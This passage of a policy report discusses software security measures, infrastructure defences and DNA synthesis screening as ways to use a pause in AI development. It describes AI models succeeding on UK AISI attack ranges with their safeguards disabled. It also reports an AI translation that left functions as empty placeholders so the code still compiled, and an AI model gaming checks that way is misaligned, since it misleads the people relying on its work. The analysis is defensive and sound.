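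Google's Android phone system shows the effect over several years. Memory errors made up 76 percent of Android's flaws in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. In 2025, the share fell below 20 percent for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

Google concentrated on writing new code in Rust and left much of the old code alone. This reduces the number of flaws programmers add. In the earlier repair calculation, the number of flaws settled at about 72. If 70 percent of the new flaws were memory errors and programmers stopped making them, the number would settle at about 22.

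Google found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even the top of a 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.1 per million, some 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. A bigger reason for caution is that people have had much longer to search the older code.

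Converting old code also removes flaws that nobody can find yet. In the earlier example with 10,000 hidden flaws, three years of repair left 11,688 flaws in total. Converting the code to safe Rust would leave about 3,800 without those repairs, if memory errors are as common among hidden flaws as among reported ones.

### Formal verification

Formal verification can show that a program does its job, which Rust's compiler does not check. It is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, which might state that one application can never change another's memory without permission. A separate program called a checker tests each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

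The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps other programs apart). Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* describes the first completed proof, from 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its developers verified 7,500 of them with a 200,000-line proof. The project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools, and the developers thought they could repeat it in under 10. They found 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing and early student projects had caught only 16.

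According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that the hardware works, that a few hundred lines of low-level assembly code are correct, and that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel. It leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code and does not cover timing channels, through which an attacker learns secrets by measuring how long operations take. Developers have to update the proof when they change the verified code, and the seL4 project calls predicting the cost of that "a bit of a black art".

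DARPA tested this approach against hackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Engineers rebuilt the software of Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter, using the verified kernel seL4 on its mission computer. In 2015, DARPA gave a team of professional hackers six weeks and access to part of the helicopter's computer system, but they failed to take control of the aircraft. Some of the helicopter's software was still unverified, but the engineers had used the kernel to isolate it from the parts that mattered for flight.

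### Isolation

Ordinary software can use the same idea without a proof. Sandboxing runs a program, or part of one, in a compartment with limited access to the rest of the machine. It follows the principle of least privilege, giving each part only the permissions it needs. A browser's image reader doesn't need to open the user's documents, so a sandbox can deny it access to them. An attacker who takes over the image reader then needs another flaw to escape the sandbox.

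Isolation works on old code and takes much less effort than a rewrite. But Wallach points out that Chrome uses sandboxing and still has security problems. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into the image reader and, independently, a 10 percent chance of escaping the sandbox, the attack succeeds 1 percent of the time. If a better AI model raises each chance to 90 percent, the attack succeeds 81 percent of the time. Isolation holds up better against stronger attackers if the software that enforces it is small enough to verify, as it was on Little Bird.

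### What AI has done to the cost

Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes his far cheaper conversion of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer.

Sumner supervised as many as 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 over 11 days in May 2026. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the Rust and at least two others looked for mistakes. After translating the files, the copies fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and kept working until the program passed all of Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks. The computing cost around $165,000 at list prices, or about 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed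 a year to do the translation by hand.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026) independently found the Rust version running inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in July. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks others could repeat the process if they had a motivated engineer who knew the code well, a very strong set of tests and a large budget. Many of the volunteer projects in the Glasswing backlog have none of these. Kling (2026) also started with extensively tested parts when he used AI tools to translate some of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine.

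DARPA's TRACTOR programme, which Wallach manages, tackles the harder problem of converting C to Rust automatically, and aims for code as good as a skilled developer would write. Six teams started in June 2025, and one of them, from four universities, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*).

Intel's team has published the most detailed results, in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026). The team tested its tool on 80 small C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. With feedback from tests during translation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced versions that passed every test for 75 projects, and GPT-5.4 for 70.

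They also translated about 112,000 lines of software built on libgit2, a library for managing versions of code, and deliberately gave the AI no tests. The translation cost roughly $2,500. The result compiled and contained no unsafe code, but one command crashed immediately, and the AI had left several file functions as empty placeholders. The compiler accepted them because it checks whether code is safe, not whether it does anything useful. After eight hours of human work and another $6.50 of AI use, that command and a benchmark script ran correctly, though other parts of the program could still be wrong.

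AI can supply some of the missing tests. Intel's team had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries, each with at most 3,500 lines, for about $13 per library. On average, the tests ran 88 percent of a library's branches. Wallach still thinks it is harder to produce evidence that the old and new programs behave alike than to translate the code, and maintainers will want that evidence before they abandon code that works.

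AI is also getting better at writing proofs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) tested whether AI models could write code from a formal specification and prove that the code met it. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in a version of Rust that supports proofs, and 27 percent in Lean, a language that mathematicians use for proofs. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. Most of the tasks were far smaller than an operating system kernel, and the models did not have to work out the specifications themselves.

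*The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes using AI to convert 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust before 2030. It would cost about $100 million over five years, or $1 a line, with $50 million to $75 million coming from the US government. A new nonprofit would employ tens of specialists, choose widely used libraries that have few maintainers, and help their users switch to the Rust versions. IFP estimates savings of about $2 billion. Bun and the Intel experiment suggest that translation itself would use only part of the budget, which had looked optimistic compared with the old figure of $1,000 a line.

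### How much code could be converted

How much code developers could convert during a delay depends less on translating it than on checking the new code and getting it installed. Suppose a billion lines of critical C and C++ need converting. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* says Microsoft wants to eliminate that much of its own code by 2030, although Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* reports the company later described the work as a long-term research project. Suppose also that 100 engineers start after six months of preparation, and that converted code takes two more years to replace the old version in use.

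| Lines per engineer per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 1% converted, none in use | 5% converted, 1% in use | 17% converted, 14% in use |
| 500,000 | 3% converted, none in use | 13% converted, 3% in use | 48% converted, 38% in use |
| 2 million | 10% converted, none in use | 50% converted, 10% in use | All converted and in use |

The top row is Sumner's estimate for work by hand. The bottom row is about a ninth of his pace converting Bun, to allow for poorly tested code and for persuading maintainers to accept the result. The middle row is close to IFP's plan, which would need 50 engineers to convert 400,000 lines a year each. At the middle rate, 1,000 engineers could convert everything in two and a half years, but few people know these programs well enough to supervise the work.

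Proofs would cover far less code. If verifying 7,500 lines takes 10 person-years, 100 engineers could verify about 75,000 lines a year, enough for several small kernels or controllers. Even if AI made the work a hundred times faster, the same engineers would need more than a century to verify a billion lines.

Most old code would therefore still be unconverted after a three-year delay, so the order of work matters. Wallach would start with parsers, the parts of a program that read files and messages from outside. He says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80 percent of catalogued flaws in C and C++ programs. Google has already replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format. Converting a few percent of the code could remove a much larger share of the flaws that attackers can easily reach.

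New hardware can protect some of the remaining software without a rewrite. Recent iPhones and Macs label blocks of memory and stop a program that tries to write to a block with the wrong label. Owners of older machines would have to replace them to get this protection.

Existing models can already do these conversions, so a cap on training would not prevent them.

### What attackers could still use

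Translation introduces new errors. Sumner counted 19 known regressions in Bun, all since fixed. In one, a line looked almost the same in Zig and Rust, but Rust dropped it from the finished program, so a necessary step never ran. About 4 percent of Bun's Rust code was still in unsafe blocks. The potential flaw in Android's Rust was also in unsafe code, but another protection made it impossible to exploit, and Google fixed it before release.

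A program that stops safely can still cause harm. Wallach notes that a Rust program at Cloudflare halted on an unexpected value in November 2025 and caused an outage. A crash is usually better than a takeover, but the operator of a pump or a power station still needs a way to keep the equipment running.

Memory safety does not prevent many other flaws. Log4j, the source of a worldwide security emergency in 2021, was written in Java, which already prevents most memory errors. The WordPress flaw that GPT-5.6 found for $25 was in code written in PHP, which also manages memory for the programmer. Neither Rust nor a proof would have helped the Flemish supplier whose administration system had a weak password. Wallach adds that safe languages would not stop attacks such as Spectre, which extract secrets by exploiting the way processors run instructions before it is certain they are needed.

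A stronger attacker can still break in through the flaws that remain. In the earlier example of a program with 1,150 flaws, removing 70 percent of them would leave 345. An attacker with a 1 percent chance of using each flaw in a given week would still have a 97 percent chance of breaking in that week. For the weaker attacker, with a 0.1 percent chance per flaw, the same reduction would cut the chance from 68 to 29 percent.

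These limits are relevant to Buterin's claim that the endgame of cybersecurity strongly favours defence. Buterin supports it with a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but the trend comes from an AI-generated survey and assumes top-quality security techniques, so it is weak evidence about typical software. He accepts that an attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug finder would do well in the short term. He also expects people to use much of the gain from better tools to write more code for less critical components. For hardware, he wants designs that people can verify.

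His claim is most convincing for small programs with a narrow job, such as the kernel on Little Bird, where a proof can rule out a takeover through the verified code. It is much weaker for a hospital network with thousands of programs, old equipment and staff who can lose their passwords. Buterin describes where cybersecurity might end up if highly capable AI does the work, but does not say how long the transition would take. On the middle assumptions in the table, more than 60 percent of the old code would still be in use after ten years, so a delay of two or three years would end long before the transition was complete.

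## Power, water, hospitals and other critical infrastructure

Software takes years to rebuild, and the equipment it controls takes longer to replace. A large power transformer can run for 40 years and a pump controller for 20. Updating either can be difficult because a water company that stops a treatment plant, for example, still has to supply its customers. Many operators also have no security staff. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 3,300 people.

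### How an intrusion reaches physical equipment

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The simplest are controllers, which might read a temperature and switch a heater on or off. Operators in a control room watch the readings and send commands, and engineers use separate workstations to reprogram the controllers. Most organisations connect the control room to their office network, because managers want production figures and contractors want remote access.

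An attacker typically enters the office network by using a stolen password or exploiting a software flaw, then finds an account or machine that can reach the control network. After learning how the plant works, the attacker sends commands that the equipment accepts as genuine. The harm depends on the industrial process, the safety devices and how soon staff notice. In Ukraine, attackers using malware called FrostyGoop left more than 600 apartment buildings without heating for two days in sub-zero weather, according to the security team Unit 42.

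Attackers may wait years before doing damage. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had broken into the office networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The group mostly used valid accounts and tools already on the machines, so antivirus software had little to detect. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt operational technology in a crisis or war. China denies responsibility.

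Nobody has publicly linked an outage to Volt Typhoon, so the agencies inferred its purpose from its targets and behaviour. The length of its stay matters for a delay because a utility could spend three years strengthening its outer defences while an intruder already inside its network remained there, ready to use better AI when development resumed.

### The attacks on refrigeration controllers

Overnight on 11 October 2026, attackers set refrigeration systems at about 700 French supermarkets to defrost. Some units reached 50°C and some caught fire. Many of the controllers were on the internet, so the attackers did not have to go through an office network to reach them. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* quotes a manager who thinks the attack on his store began at about 11 pm. Nobody there noticed until a delivery driver found the stock room flooded at 4 am.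 A second wave in early November hit more than 100 sites in at least ten other countries.

Manufacturers had designed the controllers for technicians working on site, but retailers later put them online so that contractors could work remotely. Danfoss, one of the manufacturers, said most of the affected equipment was old and no longer received updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). Updating the rest can be slow. Technicians have to update some systems by plugging a USB stick into each device, according to a security engineer quoted in Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*.

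The same engineer said "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". Investigators have not confirmed how the attackers got in, and Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* notes there is no public evidence that AI agents took part. France blames the first wave on a unit linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to The National Wales' *Hackers hijack supermarket fridges across Europe*. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers target French blood service fridges following supermarket attacks* reports that two Russia-aligned groups claimed responsibility for the campaign.

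Retailers had some warning in August, when researchers demonstrated that an intruder could turn off the cooling through one Danfoss controller while showing staff normal temperatures. A scan that month found 3,726 of these controllers on the public internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* reports that even after the October attacks, nearly 5,000 Danfoss systems were online in the week before the second wave. The owners had enough time to disconnect them, so extra years would not have helped unless something had also made them act.

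### Simulated attacks by AI models

UK AISI tests AI models on simulated networks called ranges. The table shows three of them.

| Range | Simulated target | Result | Defences during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company network | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version in 6 of 10 | No active defenders or defensive tools |
| Cooling Tower | Network with operational technology | Mythos Preview failed in April, and the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts | No active defenders or defensive tools |
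| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none | Automated protection on each machine, but no human or AI responders |

Only the Cooling Tower range tests attacks on operational technology. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing section, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded. This is stronger evidence of that skill, though the networks were small and the model started with access to them.

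Zero Energy, a cyber range that UK AISI announced on 1 December, was much harder. UK AISI had not planted a way in, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI had turned off the models' safeguards.

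The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that these results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But a small water company may have no such team, so a test range without defenders is fairly realistic in that respect. The NCSC expects open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027. Capping frontier training now would probably not prevent that, so infrastructure operators need some defences within months.

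### Defences that take days to months

**Removing equipment from the internet** is the quickest measure. CERT-FR, the French government's incident response team, advised owners to take the refrigeration controllers' management pages off the public internet and restore remote access through protected networks. After the first wave of attacks, the number of exposed controllers in France fell from 1,853 to 316, a drop of 83 percent in under four weeks, according to IntelFusions' *Over 5,000 fridge systems still exposed after store attacks* (2026). Some of the drop may come from stores that disconnected equipment only after it was attacked. If each of the 700 attacked stores had one controller, those stores could account for almost half of the drop.

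More than 5,000 refrigeration devices from the same manufacturers were still exposed in early November. Disconnecting a device is quick, but its owner first has to know it is online and arrange for a contractor to visit if something goes wrong. Eurasia Review suggests deciding in advance who may cut off remote access in an emergency and which services must keep running.

**Separating networks** keeps most office machines from reaching the control system. In November, attacks affected 23 stores of the Swedish chain ICA, all of which had connected their refrigeration outside the chain's centrally managed network, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. This suggests that the managed network helped protect the stores on it, although they may have used different controllers.

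A small mistake can undo the separation. Specialists spent months building the network in Zero Energy, but a misconfigured router let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside it and reach protected services directly. A utility with old equipment and incomplete diagrams is likely to make more mistakes, and it will often have to wait for a planned shutdown to fix them.

**One-way links** are stricter. A data diode lets data travel in only one direction, for example with a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the office side. Managers can see the plant's readings, but nobody can send a command back through the link, whatever software they use. US nuclear plants use data diodes. Technicians can't use the link for remote repairs, and an attacker can still get in by another route, such as an infected USB stick.

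**Manual operation** lets staff keep a service running after an attack succeeds. Tim Conway, an instructor at the security training organisation SANS, says the aim of a military cyber exercise is to learn to "operate critical infrastructure through a successful attack".

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments and then stolen passwords for the control systems. They cut the power by opening circuit breakers remotely, which disconnected 30 substations at one company. They also damaged communications equipment at substations so that operators could not close the breakers remotely.

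Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power in one to six hours. The journalist Kim Zetter reported that more than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working and staff were operating breakers manually. Without manual control, the outage could have lasted much longer, though the companies would presumably have repaired the electronic controls faster.

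Manual operation works less well if the attacker hits many sites at once. Suppose a company has 20 crews and each can restore four sites a day. They could restore 30 substations in under half a day but would need more than 12 days for 1,000. In December 2025, attackers targeted Polish substations that connect wind and solar farms to the grid. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* notes that such substations usually have no staff on site. The attack caused no blackout, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), but a larger one could leave crews with many sites to visit.

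Hospitals can fall back on paper records, but patients may suffer. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, studied older Americans who were already in hospital when a ransomware attack began. Normally about 3 in 100 such patients die in hospital, but during an attack about 4 in 100 did. Drills would help, but staff cannot do by hand everything that monitors and laboratory systems do.

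**Tested backups** of operational technology need to include controller programs and settings as well as office files. An engineer can copy many of these programs and settings in days, but testing the copies may require spare hardware or a shutdown. Staff also have to check the physical process after restoring a system, because a restarted freezer controller, for example, may still have the attacker's temperature settings.

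### Defences that take years

Mechanical safety devices limit the harm that false commands can do. For example, a separate thermostat could cut power to a freezer's defrosting heater above a safe temperature, even if the controller signaled it to stay on. An intruder could still switch off the cooling and spoil the food, but could not use the heater to start a fire. The part is cheap, but an engineer has to choose the right limit for each kind of freezer, and someone has to install it.

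A safety device has to be independent of the computers it protects against. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers were meant to shut the plant down in dangerous conditions, but they were computers that could be reprogrammed, unlike a mechanical relief valve. The plant did shut down, apparently because the attackers made a mistake.

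Spare parts matter if an attack destroys equipment. In a 2007 test called Aurora, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wrecked a large diesel generator by remotely operating a circuit breaker. Large power transformers, which change electricity from one voltage to another, would be among the hardest equipment to replace because they can weigh 100 to 400 tons and are usually made to order. There is no public record of a cyberattack destroying one.

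In the second quarter of 2025, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for one that connects a power station to the grid, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Power transformer prices were 77 percent higher than in 2019. The US Department of Energy put the price of a large transformer at about $2 million to $7.5 million in 2010. If prices stayed flat until 2019 and then rose by 77 percent, a large transformer would now cost about $3.5 million to $13 million.

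If a government needed six months to find the money and agree on designs, ordinary power transformers would arrive just under three years after the start of a delay, at 2025 delivery times. Power station transformers would arrive about three months after a three-year delay had ended. A hundred spares at $8 million each would cost $800 million, excluding transport and storage.

Standard designs could make spare transformers more useful. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security showed that crews could move and install a specially designed emergency transformer in less than a week. A delay might also shorten the wait for new transformers. Data centres compete with utilities for them, so a compute cap that slowed data-centre construction could free some factory capacity.

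### Choosing what to protect

No utility can do all of this everywhere. INL developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering to help an organisation find the few events it could not tolerate and make them physically harder to cause. A blood bank could use its four stages as follows:

- **Consequence prioritisation.** Managers and engineers decide which events would be worst. The blood bank might choose the unnoticed loss of its whole stock.
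- **System-of-systems analysis.** They map everything that event depends on, including the cold rooms, alarms, electricity supply and the contractor's remote connection.
- **Consequence-based targeting.** They plan the attack from the attacker's point of view. An intruder might enter through the contractor, raise the temperature and falsify the readings.
- **Mitigations and protections.** They change the system so that this plan fails. A separate thermometer could sound an alarm without using the contractor's network.

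In November, attackers compromised a supplier to the French blood service and tampered with refrigeration at three of the service's sites. The supplier's monitoring did not raise the alarm, but according to Tom's Hardware, the service's own alarm system detected the problem and staff moved the stock without losing any.

This method can be more useful than a long list of software flaws, because an independent alarm works whichever flaw the intruder used. But it depends on the engineers imagining the right event, and it takes time from the few people who know the plant best. INL tried it with Florida Power & Light, one of the largest American electricity companies. A small water system would need outside help to do the same.

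### Programmes and staff

Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, summarises the problem in the trade magazine POWER as "minutes to exploit, months to recover". He expects AI to leave a lot of software and firmware (the software built into devices) unsupported, as suppliers concentrate on securing current versions. His company sells security services to infrastructure operators, but the supermarket attacks support his concern about old equipment.

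Hospital devices can go unpatched for over a year even when their makers still support them. In May 2024, ARPA-H announced UPGRADE, a programme with more than $50 million in funding that aims to cut the time between finding a flaw and safely installing a repair to days. The programme is meant to build digital copies of hospital equipment, search them for flaws, develop repairs automatically and test those repairs before anyone changes a real device. If it succeeds, it would remove much of the testing work, but hospitals would still have to choose when to take devices out of use.

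Staff at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, fell from about 3,400 at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of that year. If each of the 50,000 community water systems needed five days of an expert's time to list its equipment, disconnect what should not be online and make backups, the work would take over 1,100 people a full year, at 220 working days each. That is nearly half of CISA's reduced workforce, and many of its staff do other kinds of work.

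Training more people is possible but slow. INL has taught industrial cybersecurity since 2007 and has nine full-time instructors, according to its *Cyber escape rooms*. The 233rd session of one course had 43 students. If every session had been that size, the course would have trained about 10,000 people from around the world, far fewer than there are water systems in the United States.

### What one, three and ten years could deliver

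Replacing old controllers would take longest. If a controller lasts 20 years and owners replace it only when it wears out, about 5 percent would be new after one year, 15 percent after three and half after ten. Doubling the pace would replace them all in ten years, but only 30 percent in three.

The table assumes that work starts immediately, that operators have the money, and that governments train or hire more people to help small sites. The entries are judgements, except for the figures for controllers and the transformer delivery times.

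| Defence | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing equipment from the internet | Most exposed equipment that owners know about | Nearly all, with regular scans for new exposure | The same, if scanning continues |
| Separating networks and adding one-way links | The worst gaps at large operators | Most large sites and some small ones | Nearly all important sites |
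| Manual operation | Written plans and first drills | Regular drills, with manual controls added at the most important sites | Manual controls built into most new equipment |
| Tested backups | Copies at most large sites, with few full tests | Full tests at most large sites and copies at many small ones | Regular tests nearly everywhere |
| Mechanical safety devices | Simple devices at a few sites | Protection against the worst events at large sites | Protection at most sites that need it |
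| Spare large transformers | Orders placed, few or none delivered | First deliveries | A substantial reserve |
| Replacing old controllers | 5 to 10 percent | 15 to 30 percent | 50 to 100 percent |

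## Screening DNA synthesis orders

Synthesis screening means checking DNA orders and customers before making the DNA. An attacker building a virus from published genetic data usually needs to buy DNA from a specialist supplier, and those purchases are much easier to watch than the thousands of sites that power and water companies have to protect. How useful screening is depends partly on how many more people could produce a pathogen with AI's help.

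### What AI adds for a novice

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters turned off.

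Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 percent, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 17 percent. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

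The other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. With all the tasks pooled, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

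*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' conversations with these mid-2025 models. It found that the models were often wrong, for example about which DNA fragments to use, and that 2026 models gave more accurate answers. Bad advice, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, therefore held the novices back. Another laboratory trial would be needed to find out whether better answers would help more of them finish.

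Written tests also show that novices using AI score lower than the models do alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports results from a SecureBio test of practical virology. Leading experts scored 22 percent on average, novices using AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own. The novices may have used older models, which would explain some of the difference.

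Automated laboratories could make hands-on skill less important. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to one and tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The cost of making a standard protein fell by about 40 percent, but people still had to keep the laboratory running.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for laws that require suppliers to screen DNA orders, as the think tank FAI describes in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their support is some evidence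 that they don't expect safeguards on AI models to be enough.

The researchers in Hong's trial supplied the DNA fragments, so the participants never had to buy them from a company, which is the step that screening controls.

### How suppliers check an order

Anyone can store a virus's genome as text, and scientists have published many viral genomes, but the text does nothing until somebody turns it into a molecule. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call synthesis a choke point for this reason. Scientists first showed the danger in 2002, when they made poliovirus chemically. Others have since rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus and horsepox, a relative of smallpox, according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. AI can supply more designs and better advice, but its user still has to get hold of the DNA.

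A careful supplier handles an order in five steps:

1. The customer sends the supplier a file containing the sequence.
2. Software compares it with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. The supplier checks who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for. US government guidance extends this to everyone who will receive a sequence of concern, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.
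4. If the software finds a match, a specialist decides whether it is a real hazard and whether the customer has a good reason to order it. A vaccine laboratory often does.
5. The supplier makes the DNA, refuses the order or reports it to the authorities, and keeps a record.

Human review is the expensive part of screening. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that DNA was getting cheaper while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed, because a near match takes up a highly paid employee's time. Suppose review adds an average of $2 per order. That is 2 percent of a $100 order, but 10 percent if the price of the same DNA falls to $20. A supplier that skips review can then undercut its competitors by a larger percentage.

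### The 1918 influenza test

In October 2023, a team led by MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt tested whether suppliers would stop a dangerous order. Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, told a US Senate committee that the team, with FBI approval, had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. That virus killed more than 50 million people. According to a report published by UNMC, the team lightly disguised the orders and also obtained the genetic material for the poison ricin.

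Thirty-six of the 38 companies shipped fragments. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that these included 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members follow a shared screening protocol. Only one company recognised a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. The hazard was hard to recognise partly because each company saw only its own order.

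The test is three years old and measured only whether companies would ship the pieces, not whether a novice could turn them into a virus. Hong's participants found that kind of work very hard. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a wider test, planned by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium for 2024 and 2025, that would vary the customers as well as the sequences. Varying the customers can reveal more because a supplier may reasonably treat a well-known university differently from a stranger.

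Esvelt put only part of the blame on suppliers, many of which were screening at their own expense, because governments had not required the whole industry to screen. Suppliers largely agree that it should be required. Gammack, who heads a synthetic DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible firms consider the current system insufficient and want enforceable national standards. He has a commercial interest in making his competitors bear the same costs, but this competition is also his argument for standards, since a firm that does no screening can win the orders that others refuse.

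### Proteins redesigned by AI

The 1918 test used a known virus, but AI protein design tools can greatly change a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its function. Screening software that looks for similarity to known threats may then miss the redesigned protein.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happened. They used openly available AI tools to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

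Thousands of variants passed undetected. GlobalSpec reports that the team then worked with the screening companies on updates, after which the systems caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences. These figures do not show how much detection improved, because the first covers all the variants and the second only the most worrying ones. No one knows how many of the variants would work as proteins. If most would not, few of the 3 percent that still got through would be dangerous.

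The screening companies released the updates before the study appeared. A few screening companies serve many suppliers, so one update can protect a large part of the market. But those updates dealt with the design tools of 2025. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, says that newer AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further updates. It cites pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra.

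A longer-term solution is to predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting future synthetic proteins of concern a significant challenge. US rules were due to move in this direction on 13 October 2026, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that the government had not issued the guidance suppliers needed. Predicting function depends on AI, so a delay could hold back improvements to screening tools as well as design tools.

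### The law in December 2026

Suppliers began screening orders voluntarily in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), which describes the US approach as a series of reactive steps. In April 2024, the White House issued a framework requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy their DNA from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, the president ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

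The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out its main requirements:

- Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
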